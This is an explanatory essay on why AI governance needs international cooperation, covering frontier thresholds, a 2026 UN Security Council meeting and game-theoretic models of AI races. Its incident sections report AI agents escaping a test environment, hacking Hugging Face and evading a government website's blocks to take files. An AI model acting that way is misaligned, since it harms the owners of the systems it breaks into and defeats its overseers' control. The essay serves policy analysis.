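# Why AI governance needs international cooperation, and what the major AI-developing states would have to accept

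## What is being claimed, and which states are meant?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the rules and institutions through which states jointly steer how companies and government agencies build and use AI. It covers issues from privacy to autonomous weapons, but since about 2023 much of the debate has focused on the most capable general-purpose systems. People may use them to make weapons or attack computer networks, their developers may lose control of them, and whoever owns the best ones may gather too much power. Many scientists, officials and company heads argue that no country can deal with these dangers alone. No treaty yet limits how far or how fast anyone may develop these systems, and it is unclear what the leading states would have to accept in one.

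### Frontier models and the rules for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out a long task on a computer. A model that counts as frontier this year drops out once better ones arrive, so a law needs a more fixed threshold. One common choice is the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from the company that makes the Claude models, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A regulator can apply such a test before the model exists. But the FLOP count measures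 capability only indirectly, and better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of FLOP.

A company needs chips, data and researchers to build a frontier model. The chips supply compute, the processing power for training and running AI. During training, the company feeds huge collections of text, code and images through the model on many thousands of specialised chips, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Researchers choose the design and the training methods, though AI systems now do part of that work. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, so some developers guard their weights closely. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download. Governments can control the movement of chips more easily than that of weights, because chips are physical goods from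 a handful of factories and customs officers can stop them at a border, while weights are a file that can be sent over the internet.

A law binds whoever falls under one state's jurisdiction, and courts can enforce it. One example is California's SB 53, which requires transparency from frontier developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists it beside similar bills in New York and Illinois. Courts cannot enforce a voluntary commitment, so Anthropic could withdraw its September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators standing access to its work. A treaty creates binding obligations under international law for states, not companies. A government that accepted a duty to test frontier models would still have to pass a law making its companies do the testing. Leaders also make political statements, which announce an aim without creating a legal duty. For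 example, when Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

### The states that build and the states that supply

Very few states can build frontier models. Companies in the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind works from London under American ownership, but any agreement on frontier models would depend on the United States and China.

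Some would count only the United States as a major AI-developing state. The essay *America First* argues that no other country can produce a frontier model and that China merely has the only other serious AI sector. The disagreement is partly about whether "frontier" means the single best models or the leading group, and partly about how far behind China is. But a state that trails can later reach the capabilities the leader has today, so an agreement about dangerous capabilities has to deal with China. Both countries therefore count as major AI-developing states.

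Other states matter because they help make the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips on which developers train frontier models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is their only commercial supplier. Japan provides other chipmaking machines and many of the specialised chemicals. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. These places would have a say even without frontier models of their own, because an agreement to count chips, or to withhold them from a state that broke the rules, would need the cooperation of the governments that license their export.

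Most of the UN's 193 members neither build frontier models nor supply the key parts, but they still bear the risks. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk should be central to setting standards for testing and reporting.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that AI governance "needs" international cooperation may mean either of two things, which are easy to confuse.

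The weak form of the claim is that cooperation makes governance work better. Two governments that share test methods and warn each other of accidents will presumably make fewer mistakes. For example, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, ahead of talks between the two countries, argues that a shared way to define urgent safety concerns and some shared research may help both governments keep human control over AI while they compete. Hardly anyone disputes the weak form. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who rejects any global regulatory scheme, wants governments to exchange best practices.

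The strong form of the claim is that governance of the gravest risks fails unless every major AI-developing state keeps its commitments. On this view, excellent rules in the United States, the EU and Japan would not be enough if China stayed outside them, nor would Chinese rules without the United States. The Toda Peace Institute comes close to this position, arguing that if the risks are as large as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described them, governance cannot be limited to a coalition of democracies.

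Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about time. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If the United States slowed down alone, it would lose the lead before the safety work was done, so international coordination is "likely required". The argument depends on its first premise. Someone who thinks a year or two of extra safety work would be enough, or who would accept a risk that is merely low, can grant the rest and still reject the conclusion. Lifland suspects that Amodei holds one of these views, but concedes that Amodei never quite says so.

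The strong form is a claim about necessity, so one good counterexample would refute it, such as a group of allies keeping the gravest risks low while another major developer ignored the rules. The claim is limited to dangers such as mass-casualty weapons (biological, chemical or nuclear weapons able to kill very many people at once) and loss of control over AI systems. Countries can adopt some other AI rules without foreign consent, as China did when it required labels on AI-generated content.

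### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, several of the best-known people in AI argued for international cooperation on AI before the UN Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security. France had convened the meeting during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The meeting followed an incident that summer in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue also addressed the Council.

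Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, told the members that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as dangers that call for cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio then asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Bengio also asked for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc noted in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Licensing goes a good deal further than reporting, because a developer would need permission to proceed.

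Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share news of weaknesses and threats. Republic World's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Top AI Leaders Warn United Nations* quotes Altman recalling that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. Dario Amodei, speaking by video, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards, systems of evaluation and verification (checking whether another party is keeping an agreement), and international reporting of serious safety incidents.

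The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes Amodei as saying, "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone." This falls short of the strong form of the claim, because it would be true even if a dozen allied democracies could do the job together without China. Bengio's remark about a threat that none can contain alone falls short for the same reason.

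UN Secretary-General António Guterres holds a similar view. He has long pressed for global governance of AI and set up an advisory body on it in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The day before the Council met, he urged world leaders to cooperate against runaway AI, which ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) lists as an existential threat alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

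Altman and Amodei run companies that the rules would cover, so their claims call for some care. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that companies which profit from AI should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts, and suggests that Amodei's proposals may be an attempt to get ahead of government regulation. That suspicion is fair, and large firms can also bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. But both executives were asking for rules that would bind their own companies, and their motives do not settle whether their claims are true. Their case is stronger because Bengio, who runs no frontier company, makes the same point about borders while also criticizing the companies. He told the Council that the race between developers "is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI,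 Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports.

### A ladder of obligations

Eleven days before the meeting, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that arranges the possible agreements by difficulty. He had changed his mind since January, when he thought it essentially impossible to slow AI down because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, as Puel recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). In the meantime, Hugging Face had been attacked, and recursive self-improvement had begun, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

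The essay proposes that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei divides this global coordination into four levels, according to 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the essay. Together with The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, it gives roughly this order:

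1. States ban the use of AI to help make biological weapons.
2. States require tests of powerful models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend).
3. States agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, that is, a worldwide cap on how fast AI may advance AI research.
4. States pause frontier development altogether.

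Each successive level requires a state to give up more and probably to let outsiders see more. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons prohibits little that most governments say they want. Testing takes time and requires giving up some secrecy. A speed limit on AI development would restrict the daily research of the leading companies, which foreign inspectors would have the most trouble observing. It would also change the stakes of cheating, because a state that ignored the limit while others kept it might end up ahead of them all. Incident reporting and the protection of model weights are not separate levels, but an agreement at any level could include them.

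Amodei's September essay raises a global pause but treats agreement on one as "unlikely", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* notes, because compliance would be extremely hard to verify, according to The Indian Express. By November, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing development was both infeasible and undesirable. Others want much stricter measures from the start. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft of such a deal. The United States and China would lead a group of states that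 caps the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research, while people could keep using today's AI applications.

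## Why can a country not protect itself with its own AI rules?

A country's own AI rules are not enough for the gravest AI problems, because a model that someone builds, steals or misuses elsewhere can still hurt people in that country. Strict domestic laws would bind the developers, data centres and users on its territory, which is enough for some problems. A worried government might prefer to pass such laws because a treaty on frontier AI may take years to negotiate.

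### How harm and capability cross borders

Australia had a mild case of this in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) entered a government portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the site blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company did not intend. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* reports that the agent obtained non-public files but apparently no personal information.

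The damage was small, but Australian law gave the government very little power over the company. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Disclosure was voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian outlet's summary of reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Albanese has since promised compulsory reporting of such incidents and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose heavy penalties. Australia should then hear of the next breach sooner, but its regulator would still need American consent to inspect OpenAI's laboratories in California.

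The break-in at Hugging Face in July was much larger. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company over six days, and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figures come from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and from there the agents collected login credentials and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend.

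Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this attack did not obviously cross a border. But the method would have worked on a victim in any country, and a government relying on its own rules would have struggled with it. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not yet know which model was behind the attack, so a regulator would not have known whom to punish. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a law requiring tests before a model went on sale in France or Australia would not have applied to it. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems.

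Contagions cross borders whatever individual countries do, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. If someone uses a model to help make a contagious virus and releases it in a crowded city, the model's developer may be in one country, the attacker in a second and most of the victims in others, whose laws bound neither the developer nor the attacker.

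Capability can also spread without an attack, when a developer publishes a model's weights. Hugging Face's staff, for example, first tried to analyse the break-in with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. An attacker can do the same, and no provider can then refuse a request or close the account. Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue in *Moving beyond competition* that the spread of powerful models to people with little infrastructure creates security problems that cross national borders. A government can forbid its own companies to publish weights, but it cannot recall copies that a foreign developer has put online.

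Thieves may also take a model that its developer meant to keep. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a kind of password that lets a program use a company's model. That theft gave access to public models, and the owner can end such access by cancelling the key, but a thief who copies a model's weights keeps the model for good. A rival can also copy some of a model's capability without its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Strict security rules in one country do little to prevent either kind of copying if a laboratory elsewhere has an equally capable model and guards it badly.

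### Moving abroad, and laws that follow

Strict rules may also drive developers to laxer countries, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Digital companies can move parts of their work cheaply. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, gives the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a generous fair-use exception, and Europeans could use the service even though the scanning might have broken the law in Europe. A country may even profit from attracting such companies, as Ireland did with low taxes and light regulation, while other countries bear some of the harm.

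But the same article describes such evasion as relatively rare, even among firms that deliver digital goods. One reason is that governments can extend their laws to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities prosecute foreign cartels that raise prices in their markets, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant, wherever it is stored. Frontier developers also can't relocate as easily as gambling websites because they depend on enormous data centres, though they can build new ones in other countries.

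The best argument that a country can protect itself is that its laws can have effects abroad. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists such laws as an alternative to new international bodies. A government can withhold chips through export controls, or it can set rules that foreign companies follow everywhere to keep access to its market, which is often called the Brussels effect. Market access gives the EU real influence over a company that wants European customers, though smaller markets have less. It gives very little influence over a thief, a military laboratory or someone who has already downloaded a model's weights. Lancieri and colleagues expect that neither the United States nor the EU will manage to impose its AI rules on the rest of the world, because other countries have too much at stake to let them.

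Many AI problems do not need international agreements, which take time and political effort. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers recommend them over domestic regulation partly because no jurisdiction can contain the harms, but that claim is too broad for AI in general.

### Minimum, sum and maximum

Economists have a way of sorting such problems. A public good is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's enjoyment does not use up, such as a stable climate. Suppose each of *n* countries makes an effort *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ* to provide one, and call the amount that results *X*. Economists had usually assumed that *X* was the sum of the efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other cases:

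- **Weakest link:** *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), so the least careful country sets the level for all.
- **Total effort:** *X* = *x*₁ + … + *xₙ*, so every contribution counts and one country can make up for another.
- **Best shot:** *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), so only the most successful effort matters.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian pictures a city behind a wall. The city's safety may depend on the wall's lowest point, on the combined work of all the builders, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies a similar scheme to problems between states, and Anomaly's 2009 review of the book lists some of the examples. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change requires most of the large emitters, but it can succeed without a small country such as Monaco. A single country could build a missile system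 to deflect an asteroid and protect everyone.

Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link case suffers less from underprovision than the total-effort case, even though any country can spoil the result. A country that does too little lowers its own safety too, and no other country can make up the difference. Underprovision is worse in the best-shot case, where each country would rather let another make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed the pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with the least free riding in the weakest-link games.

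This is less comforting when countries differ. In Varian's model, each party matches the others' effort only up to the level it would choose for itself, so the outcome depends on the party that gains least from safety relative to what it has to give up. A state that doubts the danger, or expects to gain a great deal from moving fast, would limit everyone's safety without meaning to exploit anyone. Varian also shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is likely to include a party that makes less effort.

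Barrett also describes mutual restraint, a category for goods that countries provide by refraining from something. AI Impacts (2016) gives the example of nuclear non-proliferation, which is difficult because many states have strong reasons to want a deterrent. Limits on AI development would also require mutual restraint. Each state would have to give up something it wants, which is harder than paying a share of the cost of a vaccine.

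### Which problems need other countries

National law handles hiring bias well. If an employer in Lyon uses software that unfairly rejects women, the applicants, the employer and the court are all in France. French law can hold the employer responsible even if the software comes from abroad, and lax rules in Brazil do not make the applicants in Lyon worse off. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examined nine areas of policy, considering whether effects cross borders, whether companies can seek out countries with lax rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether systems have to work together. It found that the benefits of international rules were lower or mixed for bias and data privacy, and strong for model evaluations and incident monitoring.

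Defensive research is mostly a best-shot problem. If one laboratory found and published a reliable way to keep agents inside their test environments, everyone could use it. A single rich country can fund such work on its own. But it may spend too little, for the reason Hirshleifer gives, and it may keep the results secret, because research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Even a published discovery gives no protection from a developer that ignores it.

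Cyberattack is a mixed case, closest to total effort. Every organisation that repairs its software leaves attackers fewer openings, and a government can demand better security on its own territory. Australia's systems failed to notice the June breach, and in September Services Australia, which runs the portal, took four days to investigate and report it to the national cyber agency, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Australia can fix both failings by itself. But how much security it needs depends on the attackers. In Varian's model, an attacker gives up if defence costs less than attack, relative to what each side stands to gain. Otherwise the defender has to do its utmost. Hugging Face says that AI agents make long, many-stage attacks cheaper, which would force more defenders to do their utmost. A country can pay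 for stronger defences by itself, but the amount it has to pay will depend partly on how careful foreign developers are.

AI-assisted bioterrorism comes closest to a pure weakest-link problem, at least in the supply of models, because a terrorist can look for the least guarded model that is good enough. If nine developers refuse to help with dangerous biology and a tenth publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the refusals do little to stop a terrorist who knows about the tenth model. A country therefore cannot secure the supply of models through its own law, although it can still control its laboratories and stock vaccines, and most states already have treaty duties on biological weapons. The number of developers who must cooperate also grows as older and cheaper models reach the dangerous level.

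The risk of losing control of AI also depends heavily on the least careful developer. If an AI system permanently escaped human control and could copy itself or seize resources, good practice at other companies might not protect anyone. However, far fewer countries need to act than for polio, because very few can build frontier models. An agreement between the United States and China might cover most of the risk for now, although theft and open weights could increase the number of countries that need to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination has to deal with the gaps created by cross-border development and use, which does not require identical regulation everywhere.

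### Ten developers and one holdout

The pure weakest-link rule is too pessimistic about accidents. A terrorist seeks out the least safe model, but an accident can start with any model, so each developer that becomes safer removes some risk.

Suppose that ten developers around the world each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent, so a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. These figures are only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that all ten get through the year safely is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. For independent risks *p*₁ to *p*₁₀, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₀).

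| What the developers do | Chance of at least one catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| All ten stay at 1% | 9.6% |
| One cuts its risk to 0.1%, nine stay at 1% | 8.7% |
| Five cut to 0.1%, five stay at 1% | 5.4% |
| Nine cut to 0.1%, one stays at 1% | 1.9% |
| Nine cut to 0.1%, one has a risk of 5% | 5.9% |
| All ten cut to 0.1% | 1.0% |

A country with one of the ten developers can do almost nothing for its own safety, even with excellent laws. A country with five could remove nearly half the danger by making all five perfectly safe, but the five abroad would still leave a yearly risk of 4.9%.

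In this example, when nine developers become careful and one does not, the total risk falls by four fifths, from 9.6% to 1.9%. If the example is realistic, an agreement can be useful even if not everybody joins. But the holdout now accounts for over half of the remaining risk, or about 85% if its own risk is 5%. In that last case, even if the nine eliminated their own remaining risk, the total would fall only from 5.9% to 5%. Persuading the holdout to be as careful as the nine already are would bring it down to 1%.

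The assumption that the countries' risks are independent could be wrong. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety method, they may fail together, which would make the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year lower than the table suggests. The holdout's risk may also depend on what the other nine do. It might fall if the holdout uses research they publish. Or it might rise if the holdout hurries to overtake rivals that have slowed down and takes in developers who left the stricter countries. The holdout's risk would have to rise from 1% to about 8.7% a year to cancel out the other nine countries' reductions.

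## Why might states race even when all of them want safe AI?

A state can refuse to slow AI development without being careless or hostile. It may fear a catastrophe as much as its rivals do but conclude that slowing down would only give them the lead. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when that reasoning is sound.

### A game with two states

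Suppose that two equally strong states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If both restrain themselves, they share the benefits and get 60 points each. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, for an average of 60, the same as if both restrain themselves. But racing also risks a catastrophe that strikes both states. The chance of this is zero if neither races, 15% if one does and 20% if both do. Let *D* be the number of points each state would lose in the catastrophe.

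| This state | The other state | Expected payoff to this state | *D* = 100 | *D* = 500 | *D* = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| restrains itself | restrains itself | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| races | restrains itself | 100 − 0.15*D* | 85 | 25 | −50 |
| restrains itself | races | 20 − 0.15*D* | 5 | −55 | −130 |
| races | races | 60 − 0.20*D* | 40 | −40 | −140 |

When *D* is 100, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 85 instead of 60 against a restrained rival, and 40 instead of 5 against a racing one. So both race and get 40, when both could have had 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both governments care about safety and are acting rationally. Both would gladly sign a treaty, but each would then gain 25 points by secretly breaking it. They therefore need an agreement that penalizes cheating by more than 25 points.

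When *D* is 500, a state prefers restraint if the other is restrained (60 against 25) but still prefers to race if the other races (−40 against −55). This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. The outcome is stable whether both states restrain themselves or both race, because neither would want to change course alone. An agreement is useful mainly because each side then knows what the other will do. Penalties matter less, since neither state gains by cheating a partner who keeps the deal, but each needs some assurance that the other is keeping it, for instance from inspections.

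When *D* is 1000, restraint is better in every case, though only slightly if the other state races (−130 against −140). Two governments that both believed the danger was this great would choose restraint without a treaty.

In the table, racing against a restrained rival stops being the better choice when 100 − 0.15*D* falls to 60, at *D* = 40/0.15, or about 267. The same happens against a racing rival when 60 − 0.20*D* falls to 20 − 0.15*D*, at *D* = 800. Between those values, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (40 − 0.05*D*)/(0.10*D*). An agreement therefore requires less trust the worse the catastrophe looks. A state has to be 83% sure of its rival's restraint at *D* = 300, but only 30% sure at 500 and 7% sure at 700.

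The analysis so far assumes that both states put the same value on *D*, but two governments that sincerely want safe AI may value it differently and so face different incentives. If one sets it at 500 and the other at 100, the less worried state races regardless, and the more worried one, knowing this, races too. If the more worried state instead sets it at 1000, it holds back and accepts the risk its rival creates.

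### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who call the race unstoppable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research institute RAND, models two identical countries choosing between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If the advantage of coming first outweighs the added risk, both tend to accelerate, even where both would gain by changing course together. If the risk outweighs the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. So despite the report's title, the race in its model is not always a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, finds that dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions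 for cooperation too.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is so dangerous that it must be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous it has to be. Let *W* be the gain from winning and *L* the loss from doom, both relative to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If its rival holds back, a state does better to hold back too once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *L*). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

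A reader of the post objected that the prize may be enormous as well. The winner might shape the whole future according to its own values, and an ageing leader might hope that superintelligence would let them live almost forever. Someone who thinks this way could accept quite a high chance of doom.

In the post's main model, only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe, so a second racer adds no danger. Restraint is therefore never the best response to a racing rival unless catastrophe is certain. In the game above, a second racer adds five percentage points to the risk. Without that increase, no value of *D*, however large, would make a state hold back while the other raced. So whether a worried state would ever stop alone depends partly on the technical question of whether the runner-up's AI can also cause a disaster.

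### How much safety will a racer give up?

Real developers can also cut some corners and not others. Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) that allows for this. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

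Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and beating an equally careful rival is worth *se*. The extra danger costs it something only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when gain and cost are equal:

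*s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race seldom wins and so seldom pays for its own recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Here are the risks of disaster that their formulas give when *µ* = 2, a value at which differences in skill count for more than cutting corners:

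| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

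More surprisingly, publishing every team's capabilities lets the leader in a close race work out exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team. A rival that drops every precaution could overtake a fully safe leader, so the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1, it could be completely safe without being overtaken.

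In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that this warning about openness holds only for some races. In the older model, the top score always wins. They added luck, so that a state with performance *k*₁ beats one with *k*₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. If states learn that they are far apart, the one behind may give up, but if they learn that they are close, both cut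 corners. This second effect matters more when a small lead is decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that the Soviet Union did not have. The US Air Force believed its rival was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. With the satellite Sputnik, openness had the opposite effect. Everyone could see the Soviet achievement, the two countries were close in capability, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme that had been a low priority for him. These examples illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it, since the researchers picked them to fit and could not measure how decisive either race was.

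They also find that when the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, states free-ride on each other's caution and all invest less in safety. They find too that a state that fears disaster cuts more corners when its rival fears it less. An American president who cared a great deal about safety might therefore still run a risky programme because he believed China was less worried, and a Chinese leader might do the same because of a similar belief about the United States.

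### Four parameters and four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the same kind of mathematics to a moratorium on superintelligence. The preprint comes mainly from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. One of two states, the front-runner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard, and each either races or pauses. Four parameters describe their situation:

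- The capability gap Δ is the front-runner's lead.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where losing costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost *C* of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against a safe victory, which counts as 1.
- The uncertainty σ describes how unsure the states are that superintelligence can be built at all, and a high σ makes the race more of a lottery.

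If a racing state wins, it causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%. The model then has four possible outcomes:

- In "Safe Harmony" both states pause.
- In "Preemption" both race.
- In "Trust" both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race.
- In "Subversion" the front-runner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

Harmony and Trust match the games above at *D* = 1000 and *D* = 500, and Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. Subversion is new because it requires one state to be ahead.

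Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both follow the same policy, *s* = 0.85 the safety level of a racer, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ the boost it gets from racing. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If *W* falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps something, they drop to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles instead, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2. Restraint is therefore easier when the prize is smaller or when states are less sure of winning it.

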